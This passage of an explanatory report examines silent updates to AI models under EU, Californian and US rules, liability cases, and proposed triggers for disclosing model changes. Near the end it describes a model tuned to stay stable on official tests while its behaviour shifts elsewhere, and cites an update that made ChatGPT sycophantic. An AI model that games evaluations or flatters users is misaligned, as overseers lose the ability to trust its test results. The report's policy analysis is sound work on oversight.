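Writing a system prompt doesn't make the pharmacy a model provider with these duties. Its prompts and leaflets involve no training, and even companies that fine-tune a model do not automatically take on all the obligations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide from the law firm Orrick, describes a threshold of one third of the original training computation. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, a developer would need to use about 3.3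 × 10²⁴ more to reach it.

### When a provider has to reassess a changed model

The Code has stricter rules for models with systemic risk, set out in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced. In a statement included with the text, the people who led the drafting say they had between five and 15 providers in mind. Each provider writes a report for the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, to justify why the model's risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change to the model seriously undermines that justification, the provider has to complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

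This is the closest that EU rules come to forbidding a dangerous silent update. But the report goes to the AI Office, so the pharmacy may never see it. And the rules concern large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. An update that made the model refuse twice as many questions about cough syrup would hardly weaken the argument that those dangers are acceptable. If a change is accidental, as with Anthropic's server bugs, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report after it discovers the problem.

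The Code also gives providers 10 days to send the AI Office an initial report after learning that their model's involvement led to a death, and 15 days if it led to serious harm to a person's health. Providers should also tell developers and users how to report incidents.

### High-risk applications

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" applications, which include systems that rank emergency patients by urgency. The pharmacy's assistant probably isn't high-risk as long as it only uses leaflets to answer questions. A hospital that adapted a general-purpose AI system to rank patients this way would become responsible for the whole high-risk system, including the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment").

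The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires the company behind the original system to help the hospital by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and providing access for testing. The company is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to exempt it.

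A separate paragraph covers companies that supply a component, and since July 2026 it has explicitly included AI models. The developer and the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the aim is to let developers who rely on other companies' inputs meet their own obligations. The paragraph doesn't mention notice of changes, but a developer could reasonably argue that such notice is necessary information. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, this part of the Act starts to apply in December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, so no developer can rely on it yet.

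An unannounced change to the model could have serious legal consequences for the hospital. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition of a "substantial modification" as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A system changed in this way counts as new and needs another assessment. If a provider's update made the model rank chest pain as less urgent, the hospital could be using an unassessed system without knowing it.

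The hospital could try to describe likely updates in its original assessment, since changes planned in advance don't count as substantial modifications. But Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how much a model's behaviour will change with further training. The Act also makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system responsible for it. On a literal reading, this could include a provider that changes the model inside the hospital's system, though the rule seems aimed at companies that take over and alter someone else's product.

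Different authorities may also supervise the two companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the AI Office sole authority over most applications whose developer also built the model. When a hospital builds on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the application and the AI Office supervises the model. A national inspector who suspects that the model was updated without notice would have to request its documentation through the AI Office.

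### A ban that depends on safeguards

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned companies from offering applications that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers applications made for that purpose, as well as applications that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards against such output when it is foreseeable and reproducible. The EU's examples of safeguards include refusal training, prompt design and content filters, some of which belong to the provider and some to the developer.

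A photo-editing app might rely on its provider's model to refuse requests to undress people. If an update weakens those refusals, the app's developer could be offering a banned product without changing its own code. The EU expects safeguards to be reasonable for the particular system and requires companies to correct misuse that they observe or others report. A developer that had its own output filter and acted quickly would be in a much better position than one that relied entirely on the model.

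### California's chatbot law and US medical devices

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain something like a social relationship with a user. The company that offers the chatbot must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy, but it could well cover a talking toy like Kumma that befriends its owner.

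SB 243 doesn't require the underlying model's developer to tell the chatbot company about changes. If an update stops the chatbot from giving the crisis number, the chatbot company is the one in breach. Adding a crisis message through its own code would therefore protect the chatbot company legally, as well as protecting its users.

In the United States, an application that diagnoses or treats patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, a manufacturer that uses another company's software gives up some control but remains responsible for the device's continued safety. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the FDA, even if the manufacturer didn't write the changed software.

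Manufacturers can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how they will be tested. If the FDA authorises the plan, manufacturers can make those changes without a new submission. This suits a manufacturer that schedules its own updates, but it doesn't help much when another company can change the model without notice, because the manufacturer can't test the change before release. A fixed copy of an open-weight model, or a contract that guarantees notice, would fit these rules much better than an alias.

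### Who pays when someone is harmed?

No published judgment seems to have divided responsibility between a developer and its model provider after a silent update. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. A pharmacy whose assistant gives a wrong dose would probably be held responsible too. But the case involved no claim against the company that supplied the technology.

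In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot, and Google, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a US federal judge allowed her to pursue the claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable or how the companies should share the cost.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, will make such claims easier to bring. The directive treats software as a product and can make both the manufacturer and the supplier of a defective component liable for injuries. It also covers defects that arise from later updates under the manufacturer's control, and a contract can't remove the injured person's rights. A customer with liver damage might therefore be able to sue the provider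 directly, even if the pharmacy had agreed to limit the provider's liability.

The customer would still have to show what was defective, which may be hard. Neumann and Singh compare AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which a bad taste may come from the combination rather than any one ingredient. Suppose the pharmacy's dose check misses a mistake because the provider's updated model writes "half a gram" in words. Using words for numbers is not an error in itself, and the pharmacy's check had worked for months.

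*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, draws on four principles for dividing duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In this example, the provider controlled the update, but the pharmacy could have foreseen that a model's wording would vary and could have fixed the check with little effort. The pharmacy would probably bear most of the responsibility. That would change if the provider had switched off its self-harm filter without telling anyone, because the pharmacy could not have prevented the change or easily noticed it.

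### Should providers have to announce changes?

Providers sometimes have good reason to change a model before they tell anyone. If a phrase makes a model explain how to poison someone, advance notice of the fix gives attackers more time to use the phrase, and a detailed announcement would show them where to look. But developers and auditors still need to know when their test results no longer apply.

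These needs conflict less than they seem to. If a provider published a notice such as "self-harm filter changed, March 3, 14:00" once the change was live, the pharmacy would know to rerun its overdose cases that afternoon, while attackers would learn little that they couldn't learn by retrying an old trick. Providers therefore have a much stronger case for hiding how a fix works than for hiding whether they changed anything.

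Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would replace vague legal terms such as "material change". They offer numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
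| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, tokenizer or the computing power allowed per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

They expect providers to object to the cost, the extra audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes and repeating evaluations. The comparison is limited because a new drug formula takes years to develop, while a provider may need to adjust a filter the same day. But the component trigger requires only a record and a notice, so the provider would not have to wait for permission.

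The capability and drift triggers depend on how one measures change. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to compare an original model with an altered one. Their preferred method gives each model a score for each of several broad abilities and adds up the differences:

d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Here Cₒ,ᵢ and Cₐ,ᵢ are the original and altered models' scores for ability i. If one of four scores falls from 4 to 3 and the others stay the same, d is 1. If the altered model has the same abilities but refuses twice as many questions about medicines, d is 0. The researchers acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, and leave this problem to future work.

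The other method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two versions agree on 90% of the questions and chance would produce 60% agreement, κ is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.75. This method can detect narrow changes, but only on subjects that the questions cover. The researchers set no threshold for either method because they consider the choice a policy decision. They also don't count new prompts or surrounding software as changes to the model, so a rule based on their framework alone would miss much of what the component trigger covers.

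Providers will be tempted to train for any fixed test. A provider could keep its model's answers stable on the official prompts while its behaviour changed everywhere else. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this problem and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they don't expect either to solve it completely. Private tests could expose a large gap with relatively few questions. Suppose a model handles 98% of the official overdose questions correctly but only 90% of similar questions that the provider has never seen. On 200 private questions, it would fail about 20 times instead of the expected four, which would almost never happen by chance.

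Providers can't avoid the component trigger by training a model to score well, because the trigger depends on whether they changed a component. But it relies on them to report changes honestly, and the proposed list of components doesn't include the model's weights. A retrained model that did well on the official tests could therefore set off none of the triggers. The update that made ChatGPT sycophantic might have been such a case, since OpenAI's own tests didn't detect the problem. Adding the weights to the list would close this gap.

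A rule that covered every small adjustment would produce too many notices. If the pharmacy received one for each of the 223 configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis recorded for gpt-4.1, it would soon stop reading them. Providers could instead sort notices by subject, so that the pharmacy receives those about changes to the weights and the self-harm filter but not those about a new type of server.

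Regulators would still need independent testers to catch changes that providers failed to report. For six of the nine providers, those testers would first need either the safe harbour or clearer permission in the contract.
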